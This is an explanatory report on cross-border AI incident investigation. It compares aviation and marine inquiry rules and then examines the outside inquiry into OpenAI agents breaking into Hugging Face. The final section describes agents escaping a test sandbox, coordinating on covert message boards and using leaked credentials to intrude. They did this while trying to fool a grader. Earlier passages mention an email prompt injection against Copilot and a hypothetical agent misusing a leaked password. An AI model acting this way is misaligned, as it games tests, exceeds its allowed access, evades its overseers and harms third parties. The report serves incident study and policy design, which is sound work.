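# Investigating AI incidents across borders while keeping the model confidential

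## What an incident investigation is for, and what an AI model adds to it

A safety investigation is an official inquiry into an accident or near miss, carried out to prevent another. Aviation has the most developed system for this. After an airliner crashes, a permanent body of investigators collects the wreckage and flight recorders, works out why the aircraft came down, and publishes a report with recommendations for manufacturers, airlines and regulators. They leave punishment and compensation to others.

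An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or came close to causing it. Most such events never get a formal investigation, so the public relies on databases that volunteers and editors compile, mainly from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studies one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, whose founders took aviation as their model. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them, but only 48 incidents had any formal response, and news stories rarely contain the technical detail that would help another company avoid the same mistake. The paper cites one exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, which official bodies investigated because it was a transport accident. A researcher later identified twenty-four separate sources of risk from the published reports.

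Investigating an incident gets harder when a company builds an AI system in one country, the harm occurs in another, and the company wants to keep its model secret.

### Five kinds of inquiry

Under the European Union's air accident investigation law, *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), a safety investigation gathers and analyses information, draws conclusions about causes or contributing factors (conditions that made the accident more likely or worse, without being the whole cause), and makes recommendations where appropriate. Causes are the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and identifying them "does not imply the assignment of fault". The investigating body must be independent of the aviation regulators and of anyone else whose interests could conflict with its work, and it may not take instructions from anyone. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the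 international rulebook for air accident inquiries, also makes prevention their sole aim, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains.

A serious event can set off four other inquiries at the same time, each with a different question.

| Inquiry | Who runs it | What it has to establish | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | A permanent, independent investigating body | Why the event happened and what would prevent another | Anyone exposed to the same danger later |
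| Criminal inquiry | Police and prosecutors | That a particular person or company committed a defined offence, often with a guilty state of mind; in common-law countries, beyond reasonable doubt | The state, on behalf of the public |
| Civil suit | The injured party, before a court | That the defendant is legally responsible for a loss, and how large the loss is; in common-law countries, usually on the balance of probabilities | The claimant |
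| Enforcement action | A regulator | That a company broke a rule or the terms of a licence, whether or not anyone came to harm | The public, through compliance with the rules |
| Company post-mortem | The company itself | Nothing, to anyone outside; whatever lets its engineers fix the fault | The company and its customers |

Lawmakers keep the safety investigation separate from the rest because people tend to say less when they fear their words will turn up in a lawsuit. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents, and federal law prohibits the use of any part of its accident reports as evidence in a civil action for damages (GovInfo, *Title 49—Transportation*). AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation*, a guide from an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that litigants may still use the facts the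 Board uncovered, and that courts sometimes reach a different view of who was at fault. Under the same federal law, anyone who knowingly and without authority removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed civil aircraft faces up to ten years in prison.

Neither provision applies to AI developers. The protection covers only the Board's reports, so it does not protect a developer that publishes a candid account of its own failure. The penalty concerns aircraft and the property aboard them, so a developer would not face it for withholding its records.

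The aims of a company post-mortem are closest to those of a safety investigation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI set out to reconstruct what the agents had done, understand why its safeguards failed and prevent a recurrence, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. An air accident investigation could have the same aims. Unlike a safety investigation, a post-mortem is controlled by the company, which chooses its scope, who works on it and which parts to publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that developers are best placed to diagnose their own systems because they have all the documentation, but that they may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find.

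### The model and its records

An AI model is software that has learned to perform tasks from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how this works. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the connections between them have numerical strengths called weights. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after each mistake so that the model improves. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then rewards some kinds of output and penalises others, which shapes how the model behaves towards its users. The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run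 the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading system costs to develop.

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes other software such as a chat window, content filters or a connection to the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. They can be the same company, but a bank or hospital that buys access to somebody else's model is only a deployer.

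An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. It might browse the web, write and run code, send messages or spend money. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. A transcript is the record of one complete run, including the instructions, the reasoning, the actions and their results. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used about 1,300 transcripts as part of its main evidence. A transcript is the closest equivalent to a flight recorder in an AI incident, but the chain of thought is the model's own output rather than an independent measurement, and Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

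### How a model differs from a wrecked aircraft

A model is a file, and every copy of it is identical, so in principle investigators can put the same model back into the same situation, see whether it does the same thing, then change one detail of the instructions and try again. Crash investigators can't rerun the crash and have to rely on simulators, tests on components and inference. Rerunning an AI incident requires more than the model file. Ezell and colleagues list the exact version of the model, the software around it, the complete inputs and the settings of the original run. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time anyone asks for it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, warn that providers can update or retire a model without announcing it. They propose a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties a behaviour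 to the version that produced it. No such mechanism is in general use, so an outsider who tests a model months later is usually taking the developer's word that it is the same one.

Even the right version may behave differently on each run. A language model produces its output piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece, and the surrounding software usually picks one partly at random. A small difference early in a long task can lead an agent to act very differently later on. The websites and tools it relies on may also have changed. Investigators therefore have to plan for many reruns and measure how often the behaviour occurs. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, a hundred independent reruns still have a 37 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong, and it takes about 300 to be 95 per cent sure of seeing the behaviour at least once. According to the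 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a reconstruction may have picked up signs that it was being tested.

The location of the evidence probably matters most. When an aircraft crashes, the authorities where it comes down can fence off the site and take the recorders. When an AI agent causes harm, the victim usually has only the traces the agent left on their machines. The deployer may have the instructions it gave the agent and a log of the tools the agent used. The weights, the training data and the history of changes to the model stay on computers that the developer owns or rents, and often the chain of thought does too. The contents of the chips' working memory can vanish between requests. Logs last longer, but not indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic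 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers an arrangement under which they kept nothing by default. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems once those duties apply, which should help with the logs but not with access to the weights.

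Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the most durable evidence, which is often also the most revealing about causes, is the hardest to reach for the party that first suffers the harm. In one of their scenarios, the model's provider can trace a fault to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the model reaches medium confidence about its part of the explanation. A regulator who sees only the outputs reaches low confidence and cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its input.

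A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, is a real example of the same gap. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public record that the filters had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults need different repairs, and telling them apart would require the logs and the reasoning traces.

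### Four countries and three demands

The developer, the data centre, the deployer and the victim may each be in a different country. In a hypothetical case, a developer in the United States trains a model and runs it in a rented data centre in Malaysia. A freight company in Brazil uses it as an agent to book cargo space. The agent finds the schedule of a port in Kenya full, enters the booking system with a password leaked online, and cancels other companies' bookings to make room. As a result, a refrigerated load of vaccines spoils on the quay.

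The port's logs show which account cancelled the bookings and when. The freight company has the instructions it gave the agent. The data centre operator has the machines but may have no right or ability to read what runs on them. The developer has everything else. Kenyan investigators can order the port to hand over its records, but in practice they can only request records from an American company with no presence in Kenya or from the freight company in Brazil.

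The Kenyan authorities want to know what caused the incident and whether any person, or the agent itself, intended it. Somebody at the freight company may have told the agent to get the cargo aboard by any means. An outsider may have planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. Or nobody may have intended it, and training that rewarded the model for finishing tasks may have led it to treat other people's passwords as one more tool. Even an inquiry that does not assign blame has to distinguish these causes, because the first calls for the police, the second for better filters and the third for retraining. In July 2026, METR proposed that investigations of serious agent incidents should ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To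 that end, it wanted outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Even full access does not guarantee an answer. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

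The finding also has to convince people outside the country that made it. If American officials or the developer report that careless instructions from the freight company were to blame, Brazil will want to see the evidence. If Brazil concludes that the model was defective, the developer will say that Brazilian investigators never examined it. Other states believe a finding when the investigators had no stake in the result and somebody else can check at least the important steps. After an aircraft accident, experts from several countries can do that checking by examining the same broken part together.

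Both of these conflict with the developer's demand that the model remain secret, which its government may well support. A leaked copy of the weights would help competitors, and anyone who obtained it could run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that companies sometimes have to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that these limits make independent study harder. The problem is smaller for an open-weight model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Its weights are already public, although the training data and logs may not be.

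An investigation can fairly easily meet two of these demands by giving up the third. A developer that investigates itself can look as deeply as it likes and keep its secrets, but Kenya and Brazil must take its word for the findings. Foreign experts who test the model from outside, through the same interface customers use, put no weights at risk and can publish results that others can repeat, but they will learn how the model behaves and little about why. Giving the weights and training data to investigators from all four countries would do the most for depth and credibility, but the developer would have to trust four governments never to let a copy leak.

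How much an investigation conflicts with confidentiality depends on what investigators need to find out. The port's logs and one transcript could show that the agent used the leaked password, without revealing any of the model's weights. But to show that training had taught the model to treat other people's systems that way, investigators would need the model itself, the training data, or both.

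## Which states take part in an air or marine investigation

In the port example, Kenya could only ask the United States and Brazil for evidence. After an air crash, the countries with a link to the aircraft have a legal right to join the inquiry, and those that join must hand over what they know. The right comes from the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that runs the system for its 193 member states, sets out the working rules in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). Shipping has its own code, with looser rules.

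Some air rules bind states more strongly than others. Article 26 of the Convention obliges the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry, to let the state where the aircraft is registered send observers, and to give that state the findings. ICAO's Council made clear in 1951 that no state may depart from these three duties. The rest of Annex 13 consists mainly of Standards and Recommended Practices. States must follow a Standard ("shall") unless they notify ICAO, under Article 38, that their own practice differs. They should try to follow a Recommended Practice ("should"). The state where the aircraft's designer is based has a weaker legal claim to take part than the state of registration, because its claim rests only on a Standard.

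### Who leads and who gets a seat

Suppose an airliner crashes in Senegal. A Moroccan airline was leasing it from an Irish owner, who kept it on the Irish register. A company in France designed it, and a company in Germany assembled it.

| State | Its link to the accident | Its place in the investigation (Annex 13 paragraph) |
|---|---|---|
| State of Occurrence (Senegal) | The accident happened in its territory | Must open the investigation and is responsible for conducting it (5.1) |
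| State of Registry (Ireland) | The aircraft is on its register | Accredited representative (5.18); leads if the accident happened outside any state's territory (5.3) |
| State of the Operator (Morocco) | The airline has its principal place of business there | Accredited representative (5.18), with advisers whom the airline proposes (5.19) |
| State of Design (France) | It has jurisdiction over the designer | Accredited representative (5.18), with advisers whom the designer may propose (5.20) |
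| State of Manufacture (Germany) | It has jurisdiction over the company responsible for final assembly | Accredited representative (5.18), with advisers whom that company may propose (5.20) |
| Any state that supplies information, facilities or experts on request | It helped | Accredited representative (5.23), whose role the lead state may limit to that contribution (5.25) |
| Any state whose citizens died or suffered serious injuries | Its citizens were victims | An expert with narrower rights (5.27) |

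A country that made only the engines gets no automatic seat, although it may ask for one.

Senegal must notify the four other states in the example "with a minimum of delay" (4.1). It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg or is a turbojet. The rule sets no number of hours, but Senegal may not hold the notice back because details are missing (4.2). Each of the four must then send any relevant information it has about the aircraft and crew as soon as possible, and tell Senegal whether it will appoint a representative (4.6). Appointing one is a right, but it becomes a duty if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg and the investigating state specifically asks (5.22).

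If Senegal is short of laboratories or specialists, for instance, it may delegate all or part of the investigation to another state or a regional investigation body, if both sides agree. If it neither investigates nor delegates, the other four states may ask it in writing to hand the investigation over, starting with Ireland. If Senegal agrees or does not answer within 30 days, the state that asked should investigate with whatever information it can get (5.1.3). This is only a recommendation, and according to an attached note, it does not necessarily give the new investigators access to the crash site, the wreckage or anything else in Senegal. A government that can't easily block an investigation altogether can therefore still keep it from being thorough if it controls the physical evidence.

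### What the representatives may see and do

An accredited representative is a qualified person whom a state appoints to take part in another state's investigation. Most come from their own country's investigation authority. They work under the investigator-in-charge, who runs the investigation for the lead state and has unhampered access to the wreckage and recorders and unrestricted control over them (5.6).

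Paragraph 5.25 lists the representatives' rights. They may visit the scene, examine the wreckage, obtain witness information and suggest lines of questioning. They have full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible and receive copies of the pertinent documents. They may attend flight recorder readouts, component tests and simulations. They may also make submissions on any part of the investigation and join the meetings where investigators deliberate on the findings, causes and recommendations. A country with a representative can therefore follow how the lead state draws its conclusions from the evidence, and object while there is still time to run another test.

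A state whose citizens were killed or seriously injured gets much less access. Its expert may visit the scene, receive updates on progress and get a copy of the final report, but sees only the facts that the lead state has approved for public release (5.27).

Representatives and their advisers must also give the lead state all the relevant information available to them, and they may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without its express consent (5.26). States may not circulate a draft report, or any document they obtained during the investigation, until the lead state agrees or publishes it (6.2). France could see all the evidence in Senegal's investigation, conclude that Senegal had misread it, and still have no right to publish the evidence that shows the mistake. The Annex does let representatives report to their own governments so that those governments can take safety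 action.

Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has also applied to certified or authorised remotely piloted aircraft. For these, ICAO counts the remote pilot station, the data link and the associated recordings, along with the aircraft, as relevant material for the investigator-in-charge. The pilot station may well be in a different country from the crash, and in that respect such an accident resembles an AI incident more than an ordinary crash does.

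### From the preliminary report to the final one

For an aircraft over 2,250 kg, the lead state must send a preliminary report within 30 days to the other states involved and to ICAO (7.1, 7.4). This is a communication between governments. If the accident has drawn heightened public attention, the lead state should also publish a written preliminary report within the same 30 days, giving the established facts and the investigation's progress (5.4.6). If investigators find an urgent danger at any stage, they must immediately recommend preventive action (6.8).

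As the next formal step, the lead state must send the draft final report to the States of Registry, Operator, Design and Manufacture and to every other state that took part, and invite their "significant and substantiated comments" (6.3). They usually have 30 days to comment, but the lead state must extend this to 60 if one of them gives notice that it needs more time. The airline and the manufacturer should also receive the draft through their governments (6.3.1, 6.3.2).

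If a state comments in time, the lead state must either work the substance into the report or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comments. ICAO restricts appended comments to specific technical points on which the states could not agree, which excludes complaints about wording. A state can therefore put its objection on record without persuading the lead state, and readers can see which findings an informed participant rejects. If no comments are appended, readers still know that experts from several countries had the chance to object. This probably does more for a report's credibility abroad than the lead state's reputation does.

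The lead state must publish the final report as soon as it can, and within twelve months if possible (6.5). If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing progress and any safety issues (6.6). States that receive safety recommendations don't have to accept them, but they must reply within 90 days with the action they have taken or are considering, or their reasons for taking none (6.10). If significant new evidence turns up later, the state that conducted the investigation must reopen it (5.13).

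### The manufacturer's engineers

The aircraft manufacturer's engineers take part as advisers to the accredited representative of the State of Design or of Manufacture, and the company has no representative of its own. The state appoints these advisers on the company's proposal. They may take part only under the representative's supervision, and only as far as the representative needs them to be effective (5.24.1). If neither state sends a representative, the lead state should invite the company directly (5.21).

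The arrangement began as a way to get expertise. In 1962 ICAO's member states asked its Council to study whether manufacturing countries could lend "competent experts for advice or consultation" to foreign inquiries. A 1965 amendment added the rights and obligations of the State of Manufacture to the Annex, and later amendments strengthened them.

These engineers know things that investigators could hardly learn elsewhere, including how a part was supposed to behave, which loads it was built for and which faults have turned up in other aircraft of the same type. They can also help interpret the flight data. A recorder stores sensor readings, and investigators need calibration data to turn these into speeds and control positions. According to ICAO's guidance, the laboratory may need the manufacturer and the airline to verify the calibration data. The engineers' presence also speeds up repairs,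 because the company that has to change the part learns of the problem while the investigation is still running. As advisers, they must provide all relevant information available to them. However, the Annex binds states, so whether an engineer who withholds information faces a penalty depends on national law.

The obvious risk is that a company whose design may be at fault helps to interpret the evidence about it. Its engineers will often know more about the system than anyone else, and an investigation authority with a small staff may have nobody who can tell whether their explanations are sound or merely suit the company. The representative who supervises them may not be neutral either, since the government of the State of Design often certified the aircraft and may regard the manufacturer as an important national company. The manufacturer also learns a great deal about the accident long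 before the victims' families, who may be suing it. Its advisers must not disclose what the investigation has found, but they still know it when they return to work.

The Annex limits these risks mainly by keeping control of the evidence away from the manufacturer. The State of Occurrence has custody of the wreckage (3.3), the investigator-in-charge decides who examines it, and experts from other countries can watch the same test. For damaged recorders, ICAO recommends laboratories that can play back the original memory without the recorder maker's copying device. It considers the makers' standard replay equipment inadequate for investigations. ICAO's reasons are technical, but such laboratories also let investigators read the recording themselves and ask the manufacturer only to help explain it.

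The manufacturer's role as an adviser would be the hardest part of the system to transfer to AI, because an AI developer would be advising on evidence that it holds and wants to keep secret. In an aircraft investigation, someone other than the manufacturer has custody of the evidence.

### Ships: a longer list of states and no single leader

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its Casualty Investigation Code in 2008. Its first two parts have been binding since 1 January 2010 under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the third is guidance.

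The code requires an investigation of every very serious marine casualty, which it defines as one involving the total loss of a ship, a death, or severe damage to the environment (2.22, 6.1). The flag State, where the ship is registered, is responsible for ensuring that the investigation is carried out and completed (6.2). The aviation rule gives this responsibility to the country where the accident happened, but ships spend much of their time on the high seas, which belong to no country. However, many owners choose a flag for its low costs and light regulation, so the flag State may have little connection with the owner, the crew or the place where the ship sank.

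If the casualty happens in a coastal State's territory, including its territorial sea, that State and the flag State must consult and try to agree which of them will investigate (7.1). When ships under different flags collide on the high seas or in a country's exclusive economic zone, the flag States must do the same (7.2). They may also investigate jointly. If they can't agree, each keeps its right to run its own investigation, and the code has no procedure for reconciling reports that reach different conclusions.

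Other countries take part as substantially interested States (2.20). This group automatically includes the flag and coastal States, any state whose environment was significantly damaged, any state to which the casualty caused or threatened serious harm, and any state whose nationals died or were seriously injured. A state also qualifies if it has important information that the investigating state considers useful, or establishes another interest that the investigating state considers significant.

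The code gives the victims' countries a better position than they have in aviation, because it puts them in the same category as the coastal State. The country where the shipyard or engine maker is based is worse off than in aviation, because the list does not mention it and its participation depends on whether the investigating state finds its information useful or its interest significant. A rule for AI incidents based on the marine model could leave the developer's country without the automatic right to take part that the aviation model would guarantee.

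The marine right is also less definite. Substantially interested states must cooperate with the investigation, and the investigating state must provide for their participation, but both duties apply only "to the extent practicable" (10.1). National law may justify offering less. The binding part has no list of entitlements like the one in Annex 13. An interested state that guarantees confidentiality can ask for the draft report, and normally has 30 days to comment. The investigating state must consider the comments and, where its decision directly affects the commenting state's interests, explain how it dealt with them (chapter 13). It has no binding duty to append them. It must send the final report on a very serious casualty to the IMO (chapter 14), but the code sets no fixed deadline for this.

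### How often the final report appears

A right to take part in an investigation is worth less if the investigation never produces a report. *Silence as Risk* (Stovold, Wilson and Bond, 2026), an analysis from a law firm that works for aviation insurers, cites figures from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body. Of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, 57 per cent led to a published final report, leaving roughly 115 without one.

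IATA later counted reports for 2019 to 2023 and found that states had completed 63 per cent of them in line with their commitments. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier one because it leaves out 2018, probably includes reports that came out after the first count, and seems to apply a stricter test, even though it is higher. The safest conclusion is that a final report is missing for between a third and a half of accidents in these years.

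The share of investigations that produce a report varies widely around the 63 per cent average. UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*, a story from Uganda's public broadcaster, puts it at 19 per cent in Africa, the lowest of any region, and 81 per cent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. According to IATA (2026), African airlines also had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, at 7.86 per million flights. African cases make up most of the accidents since 2018 that IATA could not categorise precisely, often for lack of information.

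A missing report does not always mean a state has ignored its duties, because the twelve-month limit applies only "if possible" and complicated investigations take longer. The British authority is well funded and published dozens of reports in 2024, yet Stovold and colleagues note that in May 2026 its oldest open field investigation dated from June 2022. They identify parallel criminal proceedings as the most common cause of delay, since some countries suspend the safety investigation until prosecutors have finished. Other frequent reasons are national security and conflicts of interest where a state body ran the airline, supervised it or controlled the airspace. Some authorities lack specialists and money, and some governments do not want to publish embarrassing findings.

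A state that does not comply faces few consequences. If the lead state has not published a report or an interim statement within a reasonable time, other participating states may ask for its consent to release a statement on the safety issues. If it does not reply within 30 days, they should release the statement after coordinating with one another (6.6.1). If it refuses, they are still bound by the rule against publishing investigation documents, but they can issue their own safety recommendations after coordinating with the lead state (6.8.1). ICAO audits its members' safety systems, but it cannot fine a state or take over an investigation.

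In *Publication of final reports*, the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) joined airlines, airports, air traffic controllers and aircraft manufacturers in complaining about accident reports that states publish late or never finish. The manufacturers signed even though a report may damage one of them. Without the report, none of them can learn from the accident, and people can suspect an aircraft that had nothing wrong with it. IATA and IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) sets out the steps and deadlines on two pages, which may help an authority that doesn't know the procedure, but not one whose government has decided against publishing.

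### Amendment 20

On 27 March 2026 ICAO announced that its Council had adopted Amendment 20 to Annex 13. Several recent accidents had involved suspected unlawful interference, such as hijacking, sabotage or an attack on an aircraft. Some of the investigations had ended early or passed entirely to other organisations, so the safety report came late or not at all. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), which described the planned changes to EU governments before the vote, also identified a conflict of interest, because the State of Occurrence may itself be connected to the attack. Under the ordinary rule, a country whose forces had shot down an airliner over its own territory would lead the investigation.

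The amendment deals with this in three ways, which differ in legal force. One is to clarify that the State of Occurrence must complete the investigation and publish a final report even when it suspects a deliberate act. According to the European Commission, this clarification is a Note.

When a state has a conflict of interest, the amendment encourages it to delegate the investigation to another state or a regional organisation, or to invite ICAO or third countries to observe. It also encourages the state to release verified facts promptly. All of this is guidance in a new Attachment G, and under the Annex's rules, attachments explain the Standards but do not form part of them.

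The amendment on evidence does change a Standard, paragraph 5.4.3, which already requires states to give investigators unrestricted access, without delay, to "all available evidential material". It deletes the word "available", which the Commission thought a state could read as permission to withhold sensitive data. The new wording is stricter, but investigators still depend on the state to enforce access against its own courts and security services.

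The Commission's description of the amendment, and ICAO's own announcement of measures that states "may" take, suggest a smaller legal change than Stovold and colleagues describe. A state with an obvious conflict of interest can keep the investigation, refuse observers and break no Standard, as long as it completes the work and publishes the result. Stovold and colleagues argue that Annex 13 now treats delegation as necessary to keep an investigation credible, and that states have lost much of the discretion they used to justify delay. They were working from explanatory material, since ICAO had not yet issued a consolidated edition, and they acknowledge that the amendment introduces no sanctions. They may be right about what is now expected of states, and a government that ignores the guidance will find its report harder to defend.

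The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (2026) explains that amendments of this kind become binding unless a majority of member states register disapproval. A state that can't or won't comply with a Standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The main changes apply from 23 November 2028. Until then, the 2024 wording on evidence remains in force.

The guidance may also matter for accidents caused by cyber attacks, which *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026) classes as unlawful interference and lists among the challenges for investigators. A country whose intelligence service carried out such an attack would have the same conflict of interest as one whose forces shot down an aircraft, and it would still decide for itself whether to hand over the investigation.

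## The OpenAI and Hugging Face inquiry: what independence requires

An AI company whose model does harm can decide for itself whether to hand over the investigation, as a state with a conflict of interest can under Annex 13. OpenAI faced that choice in July 2026, after its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. It gave access to three outside researchers, who published what they called an independent investigation. Whether people in other countries should accept that description depends on how much control OpenAI kept.

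### Five tests

An inquiry is independent to the extent that nobody with a stake in its findings controls it. Five questions cover most of the ways a company or government can keep control.

1. Who appoints the investigators? A company that picks them can choose people who are friendly to it, or who hope for another invitation.
2. Who sets the scope? Investigators can answer every question honestly and still miss the cause if nobody allows them to ask about it.
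3. Who controls access to the evidence? Someone who selects the documents can shape the conclusion without touching a word of the report.
4. Who pays? Investigators who depend on the company for their income, or for the tools they need, have a reason not to annoy it.
5. Who decides what the public may read? If the company can remove passages, readers need to know at least that it did so, and whether the conclusions rest on what is missing.

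The tests measure control, not honesty. Honest people can work on an inquiry that fails all five, and their findings may be correct. But a foreign government that can't see the evidence can't tell that inquiry from a dishonest one, so it has to judge by how the inquiry is set up.

### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

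OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service. On 26 May agents used a flaw in that service to get onto the internet, and around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service on 4 July. OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator rights over it, took it offline, closed some of the gaps and resumed the tests on 7 July.

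By the next day agents had set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. From 11 to 13 July agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, and it told the public the next day.

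By comparing evidence, the two companies traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents without either company examining a model's weights. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI system.

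### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under contract to METR, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They published their report on 26 August.

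The investigators had seven questions to answer:

- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they collaborate to a significant extent, and how?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

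OpenAI asked for the last of these. According to METR, the other six closely match questions in a proposal for such investigations that METR had published the day before the agreement. The inquiry left out three topics from that proposal: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair.

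Somebody who wanted to prevent another breach would probably start with training and safeguards. Leaving training out of the inquiry also skewed the findings. The investigators reported that the test had encouraged the agents to cheat. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the investigators had no mandate to follow this up. Readers therefore learn more about the faults of ExploitGym, which researchers outside OpenAI could largely discover for themselves, than about the faults of the training, which they could not.

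OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. It chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. Almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the message boards from May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

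Within these limits, the investigators had considerable access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times.

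The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI calls a "highly persistent internal model" and which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and stated that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, powered the rest. METR now had part of the access it had called for in July. It had most of the transcripts and a number of interviews, but not the training data or the main model. Without that model, the investigators could not rerun the incident with one detail changed, which was the experiment most likely to reveal a cause.

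Before publication, OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report to the company quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than a hundred times. OpenAI allowed thirty quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the explanation of how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. The parties had agreed beforehand that METR could describe the general terms of the engagement. According to a statement at the top of the report, the text notes every OpenAI redaction that was important to the conclusions.

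### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Around 1,200 of them found the main message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it.

The agents were fairly well organised. One acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its tasks on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received tasks that originated with it. Agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold or vetoing it. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances but tell the group something useful. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones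 that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. METR was less sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for.

The agents were apparently trying to get a passing grade. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents stuck with such a task looked for a way round it. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. However, the published paper on ExploitGym led them to believe that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answer. They spent the following days trying to fool this grader, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked. OpenAI had never switched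 on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR's finding on motive differs from the first accounts of the incident. In July The Decoder described a break-in to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI's technical report likewise says that agents inferred Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks. Anyone with only Hugging Face's logs would probably reach the same conclusion, because the agents downloaded private test material. The investigators could correct this conclusion because they had the agents' reasoning, which showed that many were already confident their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

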